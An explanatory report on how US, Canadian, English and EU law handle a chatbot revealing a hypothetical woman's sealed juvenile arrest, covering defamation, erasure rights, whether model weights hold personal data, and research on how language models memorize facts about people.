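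Martin also argued that the stories misled readers by leaving out how the case ended. The court agreed that a set of true statements can be defamatory if together they imply something false. It cited a Tennessee newspaper's report that a woman had found her husband at another woman's home and shot at them both. The report left out that several neighbours were in the living room with them and that the shooting was an accident, so readers would have inferred an affair. The court found no false implication in the stories about Martin, because reasonable readers know that some people who are arrested are innocent and that prosecutors sometimes drop charges.

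Reed would almost certainly lose against her local paper for the same reasons. She might have a slightly better case against a chatbot's operator if the chatbot's answer was only that she "has an arrest for burglary". A reader who didn't know her age or the year could well picture a recent crime by an adult, a false implication like the one in the Tennessee report. It is uncertain whether an American court would accept this argument. Suing would also be risky for Reed, because a California judge may open the sealed file in a defamation case and admit it as evidence.

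A state could not easily solve the problem by banning the publication of young defendants' names. In 1978 two West Virginia newspapers named a 14-year-old accused of fatally shooting a classmate at school. Their reporters had learned the name from witnesses, the police and a prosecutor, and three radio stations had already broadcast it. State law made it a crime for a newspaper to print such a name without the juvenile court's permission, but the law did not cover radio.

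In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state may not punish a newspaper for truthfully publishing an alleged juvenile offender's name that it obtained lawfully. The state's interest in the young person's rehabilitation did not justify criminal penalties. The ruling does not protect someone who steals a name from a sealed file, but Reed's paper presumably learned her name by ordinary reporting, three years before her file was sealed.

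An American law forbidding chatbots to repeat her name would face the same constitutional objection, although courts would first have to decide how far free-speech protection extends to text that a model generates. But neither case requires anyone to publish, so an operator remains free to leave Reed's arrest out of its answers.

### Countries that ban publication of the name

Canada tries to keep a young person's name from becoming public at all. Under the *Youth Criminal Justice Act* (2002), "no person shall publish" the name, or anything else that would identify the young person as someone dealt with under the Act. The ban continues into adulthood, but it does not apply to those who receive an adult sentence, and from the age of 18 people may generally publish the information about themselves. A judge can also let the police publicise the name of a dangerous young suspect they need to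 catch, but that permission expires after five days.

If police had arrested Reed in Canada at 15, the local paper could not have named her. The crawler would have copied a story without her name, and a model trained on that copy would have been unlikely to connect her with the break-in. A publication ban can therefore protect someone from chatbots even if no court applies it to a chatbot. It works less well when classmates post the name anyway.

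It is less clear whether the ban also binds a chatbot's operator. The words "no person" are not limited to the press, and the Act defines publication as making information known or accessible to the general public by any means, including electronic ones. A prosecutor could argue that a fact is accessible to the general public if anyone who asks the chatbot will get it. The operator could reply that each answer goes to one user in a private conversation, and that the next user might not get the same one. The prosecutor would have the stronger case over a generated summary that appears above the search results for a name, since everyone who runs the search may see it. Google displayed suppressed names in New Zealand in this way.

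A chatbot might also identify someone by combining sources that don't identify them separately. An article might give the school and the date, and a public post might mention which pupil was expelled that week. A model that put the two together for a user would produce the sort of identifying information that the Canadian ban covers, even though each source might have been lawful on its own.

The automatic reporting restriction in English youth courts ends when the young person turns 18, so it does not cover an adult like Reed. The YJLC guide also describes a power to restrict reporting for a person's whole life, but Parliament created it for young victims and witnesses. A defendant who wants lifelong anonymity has to seek a High Court injunction. The court has granted very few, including one for the two boys who murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993. So if an English news site named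 Reed after her eighteenth birthday, a chatbot that repeated the story would not breach the automatic restriction.

The English rule for defendants who are still under 18 applies to communications in any form that are addressed to the public or a section of it. A private reply to one user fits that description poorly. Publishers also have a defence if they neither knew nor had reason to suspect that the prohibited material was there. An operator that never sees most of its chatbot's answers could rely on that defence, at least until somebody complained.

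### Background checks and hiring tools

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US federal law, limits how long consumer reporting agencies can report old arrests. These agencies include credit bureaus and companies that sell background checks to employers. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, explain that the limit is seven years from the filing of the charge, and that it covers charges that did not lead to a conviction and applies to jobs paying less than $75,000 a year. Federal law sets no time limit for convictions, though some states do. The seven-year limit appears to work. In data from one large agency covering more than 11 million charges, no charge without a conviction appeared after the seventh year.

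The Act also requires reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, and people have sued under that provision over faulty information taken from public records. Employers must get an applicant's written permission before ordering a report. They must also give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it, so Reed would at least find out what the manager had read.

None of this applies to employers who do their own checks. Agan and colleagues surveyed hiring professionals and found that only 9% of those whose firms ran checks for entry-level jobs did so by searching court records themselves. A manager who types Reed's name into a chatbot is also doing their own check, but with much less effort.

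The Act would still matter if the chatbot's operator counted as a consumer reporting agency, which is, roughly, a business that regularly gathers or evaluates information about people to supply reports for decisions about things like credit, insurance or employment. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot has a good argument that it falls outside this definition, because it gathers text to answer questions of every kind and most of its users are not hiring anyone. A critic could point out that, under the Act, it also matters how a company expects others to use its information, and operators know that some employers look up applicants.

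The argument is much weaker for a company selling a recruitment tool that uses a language model to search the web for each candidate and send the employer a summary. In 2012 the people-search website Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had marketed its profiles to recruiters without following the Act. A company selling such a recruitment tool would probably have to give Reed the same protections, leaving out charges past the seven-year limit and taking reasonable care not to attribute the record of someone with the same name to her.

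In California, employers may not ask about an applicant's sealed juvenile record, according to Pacific Juvenile Defender Center, and with narrow exceptions may not use even an unsealed one in a hiring decision. A manager who asked a chatbot whether Reed had a juvenile record would be taking a legal risk, but one who asked a general question about her might learn of the record anyway. Reed would then struggle to prove that the record affected the decision.

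### Posts that a teenager can delete

A separate California law, in the *Business and Professions Code* (2016), covers what teenagers post themselves, such as a cruel video. The company behind a website or app must let a minor remove what they have posted, or ask the company to remove it, if the site or app is aimed at minors or the company knows that the user is a minor.

The right covers only what the user posted, not what other people post or repost, so a teenager can delete their own video but not a classmate's recording of it. The company may also keep the material on its servers as long as other users can no longer see it. The law gives the right to "a minor who is a registered user", so a 27-year-old seems to be too late to remove something they posted at 15.

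Even so, deleting a post promptly could keep it out of a model, provided no crawler had already copied it. The law doesn't require the website to find copies, but it does require the site to warn young users that removal may be incomplete. The law wouldn't help Reed, because she didn't write the newspaper story.

### Whether clearing a record helps

The moral case for withholding people's old misconduct rests on the assumption that they are better off when others cannot see it. Researchers have tested that assumption for official records, mostly those of adults, and the results are less encouraging than reformers hoped.

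J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr, in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), studied Michigan, where people had to apply to have a conviction set aside. Only 6.5% of eligible people obtained an expungement within five years of qualifying. Those who obtained one rarely reoffended, and within a year their wages were about 22% higher than their earlier wage trend would have predicted, mostly because people with little or no work found more work.

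The low take-up encouraged states to clear records without waiting for an application. Pennsylvania passed its Clean Slate Law in 2018, and officials have since sealed nearly 40 million records belonging to more than 1.2 million people. Automatic sealing also helps researchers study how clearing a record affects wages. People who apply for expungement may be unusually motivated, or may apply just as they start looking for work, so their wages might have risen anyway. An automatic law clears everyone who qualifies, including people who never applied.

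Agan and colleagues linked court records from four jurisdictions to federal tax data to study what happened when charges or convictions disappeared from background checks. In Pennsylvania, they compared people whose charges the state sealed with similar people who missed the first round of sealing because they owed court fines. They also studied the federal seven-year limit on reporting charges and a Maryland law that applies a similar limit to convictions. None of these changes detectably raised average employment.

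The one exception was that clearing a record made people somewhat more likely to find gig work through online platforms, such as driving for a ride-sharing company. These platforms run background checks but mostly ignore work history, and Agan and colleagues think this explains the overall result. On their account, people lose jobs or are kept out of careers soon after a charge, and the resulting gaps in their CVs keep hurting them after the record is cleared. Employment did fall sharply after a first charge, even without a conviction, and was still lower six years later. Some of that fall may come from addiction, illness or other troubles that began at the same time.

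*Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023) examined a California reform that downgraded some felonies to misdemeanours. People who had probably requested the change did better at work, but those who received it without asking did not, even when they were told about it. This suggests that at least part of the wage gain in Michigan reflects who applied.

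A randomised trial in Kansas avoided that problem. Harvard researchers gave some people a lawyer to help with expungement and others only self-help guidance. In the early results, according to NIJ, at least 70% of the first group cleared some of their record within about seven months, against 13% of the second. The final report, *The Final Stage Reentry Project* (2026), found that expungement made people more optimistic about finding work and housing but did not measurably improve their employment, housing or satisfaction with life. The estimates for wages were too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile gain. The researchers suspect that long waiting periods partly explain the lack of measurable improvement, which fits the idea that records do their harm early.

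A chatbot's disclosure could still harm Reed. These studies measure whether removing a record undoes damage the record may already have done to someone's working life. Reed was arrested at 15, before she had much of a career, and her problem in 2026 is a new disclosure to someone who would not otherwise have known. Hiring professionals in the survey by Agan and colleagues were more forgiving of older charges, but 15% to 25%, depending on the charge, would still have rejected a qualified applicant over a seven-year-old drug or theft charge that had not led to a conviction. The findings suggest that withholding a record would help most in the first few years, when a young person is looking for a first job or a college place.

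Sealing could make a later disclosure worse. If an application form asks about arrests, Reed can lawfully answer no in California, but the chatbot might then tell the manager about the break-in. In *Juvenile Records Negatively Impact Mock‐Hiring Decisions* (2026), 1,054 people made a hiring decision about a fictional applicant. A juvenile record reduced the applicant's chances, and a mismatch between what the applicant had disclosed and what the background check showed reduced them further. Reed's manager would be comparing her answer with a chatbot's summary, not a background check, but could still easily conclude that she had lied.

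## The right to erasure and what it asks of a chatbot's operator

European data protection law covers almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people, including newspapers, search engines and AI companies, whereas a sealing order binds the officials who hold a court's file. If Reed and her local paper were in the European Union, she could ask a chatbot's operator to stop the chatbot from telling people about her arrest. The operator would have to reply, but it could refuse in some cases.

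### From an auction notice to Article 17

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices of an auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. In 2010 a Google search for his name still led to them, although he said he had resolved the matter years before. Spain's data protection authority let the newspaper keep the notices, which it had printed on a ministry's orders, but told Google to remove the links.

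In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine's operator is a "controller" of personal data, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use information about identifiable people. Someone can therefore ask it to remove a page from the results for their name, known as delisting, if the information is inadequate, excessive or no longer relevant. The page stays online, and searches on other words can still find it. The person's rights normally outweigh the public's interest in finding the page under their name, but may not if the person has a role in public life.

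The judges were concerned that a search on a person's name gathers scattered facts into a profile. Assembling one would once have taken days in a newspaper library. A chatbot goes further and writes the profile out. The court also observed that a newspaper may qualify for a legal exemption for journalism when a search engine does not. Chatbot operators don't report news either, so they resemble Google more than *La Vanguardia*, but *Google Spain* was about links, and a court could still treat generated text differently.

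The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, broadened the right. Its Article 17 gives people the right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten, which lets them have their personal data deleted in certain circumstances. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, lists the six grounds for erasure in its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). The table applies them to Reed's request.

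| Ground for erasure | Does it help Reed against a chatbot's operator? |
|---|---|
| The operator no longer needs the data for its original purpose | Perhaps, but the operator will reply that it still answers questions |
| The person withdraws consent, and the operator has no other legal basis | No, because nobody asked for her consent |
| The person objects, and the operator has no overriding reason to continue | Yes, this is her best ground |
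| The operator used the data unlawfully | Possibly, because the rules on criminal data are strict |
| Another law requires erasure | Only if her country has such a law |
| An online service collected the data from a child who consented | No, because the story came from a newspaper |

Reed's best ground is objection, because it shifts the burden of proof to the operator. AI companies commonly rely on a "legitimate interest" in using public web pages, a legal basis that does not require consent. Under Article 21, Reed can object for reasons arising from her own situation, and the operator must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override hers.

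Article 17 also has five exceptions. Four concern legal duties and public tasks, public health, archives and research, and legal claims. The fifth, which is the most likely to defeat Reed's claim, applies where using the data is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A newspaper can invoke it easily. A chatbot's operator can argue that its users have a right to receive information. That argument has force if the user is a voter or a historian, but much less if the user is hiring for a warehouse job and has asked a general question.

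The right also has geographical limits. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice held that EU law does not require a search engine to delist a page worldwide. If a similar rule applied to chatbots, a chatbot might still tell a hiring manager in Chicago about an arrest that it withheld from users in Lyon.

### Data from a child and data about a child

European law gives adults a much narrower right to delete information about their childhood than many people assume. Article 17(1)(f) covers data that a company collected "in relation to the offer of information society services" under Article 8(1), which sets out when a child can consent to an online service such as a social network. It applies to data that a service gathers from its young users, but not to a newspaper report about a 15-year-old's arrest.

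It is also easy to read too much into Recital 65, a passage in the GDPR's preamble. *How does the right to erasure apply to children?*, from the ICO, the British regulator, quotes the key sentences. They describe the right as particularly relevant where someone "has given his or her consent as a child" without fully understanding the risks, and add that the person may use it after growing up. Recitals help courts interpret the law but don't create rights, and this one also deals with consent. The European Commission's *Can I ask a company to delete my personal data?* puts it more simply, saying that data "provided when you were a child" can be deleted at any time. That wording doesn't fit Reed's case, because Reed provided nothing to the paper.

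The provision can still help with a school scandal. If Reed had posted a cruel video on a social network at 15, she could ask the network at 27 to delete it, whereas the Californian law on teenagers' posts seems to help people only until they turn 18. If the network had made the video public, it would also have to take reasonable steps to tell other companies using the video that she wanted copies and links erased. In principle that includes AI companies, if the network knows which ones have copied its pages. This ground would not cover a classmate's post about Reed, because she did not supply it.

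Youth can still count in the general weighing of interests. In its 2014 guidelines on delisting after *Google Spain*, the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, stated that regulators would be more likely to require delisting if the person was under 18 when the information appeared, and also if it concerned a relatively minor offence from long ago. Reed fits both descriptions. The guidelines are not binding and concern search engines, but they support her case better than the provision that mentions children's services.

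### Old crimes in search results and news archives

Article 10 of the GDPR allows an organisation to use data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. If regulators applied this rule literally, a search engine would break the law whenever it indexed a crime report.

The Court of Justice dealt with that difficulty in *GC and Others v. CNIL* (2019). Four people had asked Google to delist pages about them and had failed to persuade the French regulator to intervene. One had come under investigation in France in 1995 over the funding of a political party, and his case ended in 2010 without a trial. Another had received a seven-year prison sentence for sexual assaults on children. The court held that the restrictions on criminal data apply to search engines, but only within the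 limits of what a search engine does. In practice, a search engine's duties begin when somebody asks for delisting.

The judgment matters for arrests like Reed's because the court counted reports of criminal proceedings as criminal data whether or not anyone proved the offence. When a report describes an early stage of a case and no longer matches the current situation, the search engine must weigh several things:

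- how serious the offence was, and how the case ended
- how much time has passed
- the person's role in public life and past behaviour
- the public's interest at the time of the request
- the content and form of the publication, and its consequences for the person

Even if Google may keep the link, it must arrange the results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position. For example, a page reporting an acquittal should appear above a page reporting the charge. For a chatbot, the natural equivalent would be to lead with the outcome. That would help someone who was acquitted, although employers may hold even an acquittal against an applicant. It would not help Reed, because her current legal position is that a court has sealed her record, and a chatbot that reported this would reveal to the manager that she had one.

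How far the same reasoning protects AI companies is unsettled. Google could say it merely points to pages others have written. A developer that trains a model on crime reports copies them and then produces new text, so it has a weaker claim to be a go-between whose duties begin only on request.

Two English cases show how a court can weigh requests to delist old convictions. In 2018 the High Court in London heard claims against Google from two businessmen with spent convictions, known only as NT1 and NT2. NT1 had served a prison sentence for conspiracy to account falsely, had never accepted his guilt and was still in business. The judge refused to order delisting because people dealing with him might still need to know about his conviction. The judge ruled for NT2, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to intercept communications, had shown remorse and worked in a different field. Both men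 had been adults when they offended, so neither could cite youth in his favour. The judge gave considerable weight to what each man had done since, which is also the best evidence in Reed's favour.

Reed might prefer to have the newspaper edit its own story, since search engines, crawlers and chatbots all draw on it. American courts would refuse, as *Martin v. Hearst* shows, but European courts sometimes agree. The leading case is *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), from the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU. In 1994 the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* named a doctor who had caused a fatal car crash while drunk. He served his sentence and was formally rehabilitated in 2006. Two years later the paper put its archive online, where a search for his name brought up the article. Belgian courts ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace the name in the online version with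 an X.

The judges ruled twelve to five that this order did not violate the publisher's freedom of expression. They started from the principle that news archives should stay intact, then set out seven criteria for departing from it: the nature of the archived story; the time since the events and since publication; whether the story is still of public interest; whether the person is well known and how they have behaved since; the harm caused by keeping the story online; how easily people can reach the archive; and the effect of the remedy on the press.

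Nearly all of these criteria favour Reed. Her offence killed nobody, she was 15, and she has no public role. But the ruling only establishes that Belgium was allowed to order the change, so another country's courts might weigh the same criteria and leave the article unchanged. Publishers also don't have to search their archives for people like her, because they must consider a change only when someone asks. If the newspaper did replace her name, a chatbot searching the web would no longer find it in the live article, though crawlers' older copies would still contain it.

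### Do a model's weights contain personal data?

The right to erasure covers only personal data. An answer that names Reed and describes her arrest is personal data, but regulators disagree about whether the model weights that produced it are too.

Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that merely storing a language model does not count as processing personal data. It reasoned that the weights capture only how tokens tend to occur together, so no single weight stands for Dana Reed or her arrest. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes the paper's statement that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". The authority accepts that a chatbot may still produce personal data, and that people can demand deletion or correction of the system's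 inputs and outputs.

Denmark's regulator takes the same view of models. In *Do LLMs store personal data?* (2024), the law firm MoFo concludes from this view that people cannot exercise their data rights against the model itself, and that a developer's breach of the GDPR during training does not make it unlawful for others to use the model afterwards.

Germany's federal regulator seems less sure. When it opened a consultation on AI models, BfDI (2025) stated that large language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. This is a problem for Hamburg's position. An encrypted file contains no readable names either, but it still holds personal data for anyone who has the key. If typing "Dana Reed" reliably makes the model mention the arrest, her name works rather like a key. Hamburg's defenders can reply that a plausible sentence about someone may be only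 a guess, and that extracting real training data can take a specialised attack.

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB said regulators must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Ireland's regulator had asked for the opinion during its dealings with Meta over AI training, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that a user could obtain such data through questions, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

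This is the more convincing approach, because it makes the legal answer depend on something people can test. Oddly, though, a model might fail the test because it can recite celebrities' biographies, even if no one could recover anything about Reed from it. A right to have her data erased from the weights would then be of little use to her.

Hamburg and the EDPB both treat the chatbot's answer to the hiring manager's question as personal data, so Reed can object to it under either view. They differ over what the operator must do next. If the weights contain no personal data, the operator can only be required to keep the arrest out of answers. If they do, a successful request also applies to the weights, and the operator must remove the information or explain why a filter is enough. Whether anyone can remove a single fact from a trained model is a separate, technical question. The EDPB's opinion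 also allows regulators to impose much stronger measures if a developer trained a model unlawfully, up to ordering the deletion of the whole model.

The disagreement matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer's filters don't necessarily go with them, and someone running the model on their own computer can switch off any that do. On Hamburg's view, responsibility lies with whoever runs the system that produces the answers. On the EDPB's view, the developer may have distributed Reed's personal data to everyone who downloaded the weights. The disagreement also affects companies that build products on other people's models. In *Do LLMs actually store data?*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons warns that if personal data can be extracted from a model, a company using it would have to check how the developer trained it, which would take considerable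 effort.

### Asking OpenAI to remove an answer

People who want ChatGPT to stop giving out information about them can submit a form to OpenAI, even if they don't have an account. OpenAI asks for the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's answers, links to the chats, detailed reasons for removal, proof of identity and a contact address. It also recommends including the web addresses that ChatGPT cited.

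Reed could have trouble providing the requested links because she can't see the hiring manager's chat, and ChatGPT might not repeat the arrest when she asks about herself.

OpenAI does not investigate disputed facts independently and gives weight to authoritative sources such as court decisions, so Reed's best evidence is the sealing order. To stop one company's product from revealing her arrest, she would have to send that company the order, which proves that the case existed, along with her identity document and the newspaper story. People with sealed records may reasonably hesitate to do this.

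OpenAI then weighs her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. The table applies the main factors OpenAI considers to Reed and to an invented member of parliament. Like Reed, the politician was arrested at 15 for breaking into a school, and a court sealed the record.

| Factor | Reed | The member of parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Role in public life | None | Prominent, but the break-in has no obvious link to the job |
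| Age at the time | 15, which favours removal | 15, which favours removal |
| Time since the event | Twelve years | Twelve years |
| Criminal allegation and its outcome | The story reports an arrest and leaves out the sealing | The same |
| Public interest | Slight | Considerable, and greater if the politician campaigns on youth crime or has denied the arrest |
| Effect on the person | She may lose a job she could do well | Votes may be lost, though elections exist partly to let voters judge |

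Reed ought to succeed. OpenAI considers whether information helps users assess someone's professional services, and this is the only factor that might count against her. But the break-in has little bearing on a warehouse job.

The politician's case is a much closer call, even though half the rows are identical. OpenAI treats no single factor as decisive, but says one heavily weighted factor may outweigh several on the other side. Public office could be that factor, but it shouldn't always be, because OpenAI also considers whether the information relates to the person's public role. That link is weak for an MP who has never spoken about crime or schools. The guidance gives no fixed weights, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the MP.

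If OpenAI refuses, either of them can complain to a data protection authority. If it agrees, the decision covers only ChatGPT. Articles 17 and 21 also apply to Google and Anthropic, so Reed could send them the same objection and evidence, but she would have to ask each company separately. She would also have to know which chatbots employers use.

### Whether anyone enforces it

The EDPB's register of cross-border cases contains more than 500 final decisions on the right to erasure, more than on any other topic. During 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questions. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average".

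More than half the answers in the review came from public bodies such as local councils, and most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. The review was not about chatbots, but anyone arguing with an AI company would recognise some of the failings it found. Many organisations left back-up copies out of their searches without giving a reason. Others said they had anonymised data instead of deleting it, but their methods didn't work well. A developer that declares its model anonymous without testing it would make a similar mistake.

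The organisations tended to reject either very few requests or more than half. Authorities that formally investigated found the refusals mostly justified, which suggests that some organisations hold data that the exceptions protect. These figures combine all kinds of requests, including those from shop customers and hospital patients, so they don't show how often a request about an old arrest succeeds. Job applicants like Reed were among those less likely to make a request.

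There have been few enforcement cases against AI companies. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training its models before it started training them, and that it told people too little in its privacy policy. None of the findings concerned a refused erasure request, but a ruling on the legal basis would have mattered to people like Reed, because unlawful use of data is a ground for erasure.

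On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine without examining any of this. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, but Ireland's regulator recognised its Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Garante issued its decision. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland. The Garante had argued that it could keep jurisdiction over breaches that had already ended. The judge found no legal basis for treating those breaches separately and relied on an earlier EDPB opinion that a pending case moves with the company's base until a regulator reaches a final decision.

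*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that the ruling leaves a gap. If Italy lost its authority over conduct from 2022 and 2023, it is doubtful that Ireland gained any, because OpenAI had no Irish base at the time. A company under investigation in a dozen countries could then escape every pending fine by opening an office in one of them. The judge evidently expected Ireland to take over, and noted that other regulators had already sent it their files, but no decision has followed so far. When the fine was overturned, no other European regulator had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, despite several investigations and complaints, including some about invented biographical details.

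Regulators have achieved more through pressure short of a fine. Within weeks of the Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice and gave people a way to opt out of training. Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public posts. The pause lasted almost a year, and Meta added output filters and a better objection process before it resumed. These changes help the public, but they set no precedent that Reed could cite in a letter.

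The most useful recent decision for her is about search. In autumn 2026 a court in Milan ruled against Google in a case brought by members of Algopolio, an Italian digital rights association. According to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*, the court found that Google's replies to delisting requests were too standardised and automated to comply with Articles 17 and 21. Google had until 15 November to let people attach supporting documents and to give anyone it refused a clear reason specific to their case. *Diritto all'oblio, Google deve cambiare procedura* (D'Enrico, 2026) reports a penalty of €20,000 for each day of delay.

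Google told Sky TG24 that dedicated teams already review each case meticulously, and that it would appeal. There appears to have been no appeal ruling by 30 November, when *Puoi davvero cancellare il tuo passato da Internet?* (Coraggio, 2026) described the same requirements. The order binds only Google, and only in its handling of delisting, but it rests on the same two articles that Reed would cite against a chatbot's operator. If other courts follow it, an operator that turned her down would have to explain why a stranger needs to know what she did at 15, instead of sending a form letter about the public interest.

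## Model memory and web search as sources of old misconduct

An operator that agrees to keep Reed's arrest out of its chatbot's answers has to find out whether the information is stored in the model's weights or fetched from the newspaper's site. Changing the newspaper's page won't remove the arrest from the weights, and changing the weights won't stop the software from fetching the page. Either source can also lead the chatbot to report offences that the person never committed.

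### What a model can retain of a news story

Verbatim memorization means a model can reproduce a passage of its training text word for word. If a user typed the opening words of the 2014 story about Reed and the model continued with its exact next sentence, the model would have memorized the story in this sense.

Approximate memorization means reproducing a text's content in other words. A model might write that officers detained a 15-year-old, Dana Reed, after a night-time burglary at her school, although the newspaper used none of those phrases. Staufer notes that this happens especially in larger models. Searching the output only for copied sentences will miss it.

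A model can learn to associate a person with a fact without being able to reproduce any passage that states it. When a user asks what police arrested Dana Reed for, the model might answer "burglary", which would be enough for the hiring manager even if the model could produce nothing else about the case.

Models can also infer personal details that weren't in their training text. Staufer cites research in which models inferred traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. A correct answer about someone therefore doesn't prove that the model memorized anything about them.

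Repetition matters because a story that appears only once may leave almost no trace in the weights after millions of later texts adjust them in other directions. If 50 sites had copied Reed's story, training would have adjusted the weights towards it 50 times, and most strongly towards the details in every copy, her name and the arrest. The research that Staufer reviews fits this account. Memorization increases when developers train on the same data more than once, and it falls considerably when they remove duplicates.

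Even a single appearance can be harmful, however. Staufer also reports that models are more likely to memorize rare sequences of words verbatim, especially those with little context around them. A model might memorize an unusual surname next to a case number but not a routine crime report. Reed has a fairly common name, and local papers report many break-ins, so a model is less likely to keep her story distinct from others.

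### Testing whether a model has learned a fact

Engineers who want to remove a fact about Reed from a model first need to know whether the model contains it. Staufer designed WikiMem, a dataset and scoring method, to check this for one person at a time.

In WikiMem, a fact combines a person, a property and a value (for example, Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris). It covers 243 properties from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain, including occupation, blood type and "convicted of". Each property has template sentences with gaps for the name and the value. Staufer used eleven wordings of each fact, one plain sentence and ten paraphrases, because a small change in phrasing can alter what a model produces.

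The software fills in the true value and then, one at a time, 100 false values from other people's entries. It doesn't ask the model a question. It calculates how improbable each finished sentence is according to the model, using a measure called negative log-likelihood (NLL):

NLL = −[log p(word 1) + log p(word 2, given word 1) + log p(word 3, given words 1 and 2) + …]

A low NLL means that the sentence is close to what the model would produce unprompted.

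On its own, this number would mislead. Paris is a likelier birthplace than a small village for almost anyone, and a French-looking name makes it likelier still. WikiMem therefore runs the same sentence with a generic subject ("This person") and with scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". It then calculates a score for each value:

score = [NLL(generic) − NLL(person)] − average of [NLL(generic) − NLL(similar name)]

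The first bracket in the formula measures how much the real name raises the probability of the value. The rest subtracts the rise that a similar-looking, scrambled name would cause. Staufer weights the two parts equally, so the generic figure cancels out, and the score is how much more probable the sentence is with the real name than with the scrambled ones.

Here is how the calculation might look for Reed, with invented numbers and only three of the 101 values.

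| "… was arrested for" | NLL, "This person" | NLL, "Dana Reed" | Average NLL, similar names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| burglary (true) | 14 | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| fraud | 13 | 12 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| arson | 15 | 14.5 | 14 | −0.5 |

Burglary ranks first, so the model counts as having learned the fact for this wording. WikiMem also measures how strong the association is by comparing burglary's lead of 3.5 points with the typical gaps between candidates.

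Staufer ran the test on 200 people with Wikidata entries. Half had a large web presence and half a small one, judged by the length of their Wikipedia articles, page views and the number of language editions. In Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model that anyone can download, the memorization rate was 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known.

Those figures use a strict rule, which Staufer describes in two ways that don't quite match. In one passage, the rate is the share of wordings in which the true value ranks first, and in another, the true value must rank first in all eleven. Under a lenient rule that needs only one successful wording, the rate for the well-known people in the same model rises above 80%. Luck explains little of that, because a model that ranked 101 values at random would put the true one first about 1% of the time for any one wording, and about 10% of the time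 for at least one of eleven.

The lenient rule is closer to Reed's situation, because a hiring manager needs only one question that works. Staufer suggests it may also be closer to the legal test of whether someone could extract the data by reasonably likely means.

Memorization rates rose with model size at first and then levelled off. Llama 3.1-70B, almost nine times as large as the 8B version, scored only 18.7% for lesser-known people. The larger models did rank the facts they had learned more decisively. In Mistral-Small-24B, the test found no learned facts for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, and Staufer suspects that the model's developer had filtered the training data or removed duplicates. If so, a company's choices about its data can protect lesser-known people even in a fairly large model.

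These results are not direct evidence about misconduct. Staufer tested five ordinary properties: occupation, language, birthplace, citizenship, and sex or gender. The dataset also includes "convicted of", but Staufer did not test it. The rate for offences could be lower, since most people's jobs appear online more often than their arrests, or much higher for someone known mainly for a crime. Even the lesser-known people in the study had Wikidata entries, unlike Reed.

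### Commercial models and ordinary people

The WikiMem method needs the probability of a sentence that the researcher supplies, but commercial chat services generally report probabilities only for text the model generates, if they report them at all. To work without these probabilities, Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, cut the last word of each sentence to its first two letters, as in "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and told the model to complete it. They repeated this with 20 random pairs of letters and up to five wordings, then checked whether the answers converged on one value.

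One study tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok-3, on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. The answers converged much more for the famous people, which suggests that the method detects something real. But convergence did not reliably indicate that an answer was true. Many models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. For the number of someone's victims, the usual answer was "0", a harmless default.

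In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), 303 ordinary residents of the European Union used a tool based on this method to look themselves up in GPT-4o. They chose which of 50 features to test. The model was right at least 60% of the time on 11 of them, including sex or gender (94%), sexual orientation (83%), native language (78%) and eye colour (74%). Its average accuracy across all the features people chose was 45%.

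GPT-4o had not necessarily memorized the eye colour of 300 strangers. Staufer and colleagues argue that simple guessing can't explain the results, because accuracy stayed high for less common traits such as blue eyes. But the tool also sent the model the first two letters of the true answer, and "bl" makes "blue" easy to guess. Names gave clues too. Accuracy was 50% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, against 28% for the others. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody can tell from an answer alone whether a model memorized a fact, inferred it or guessed correctly.

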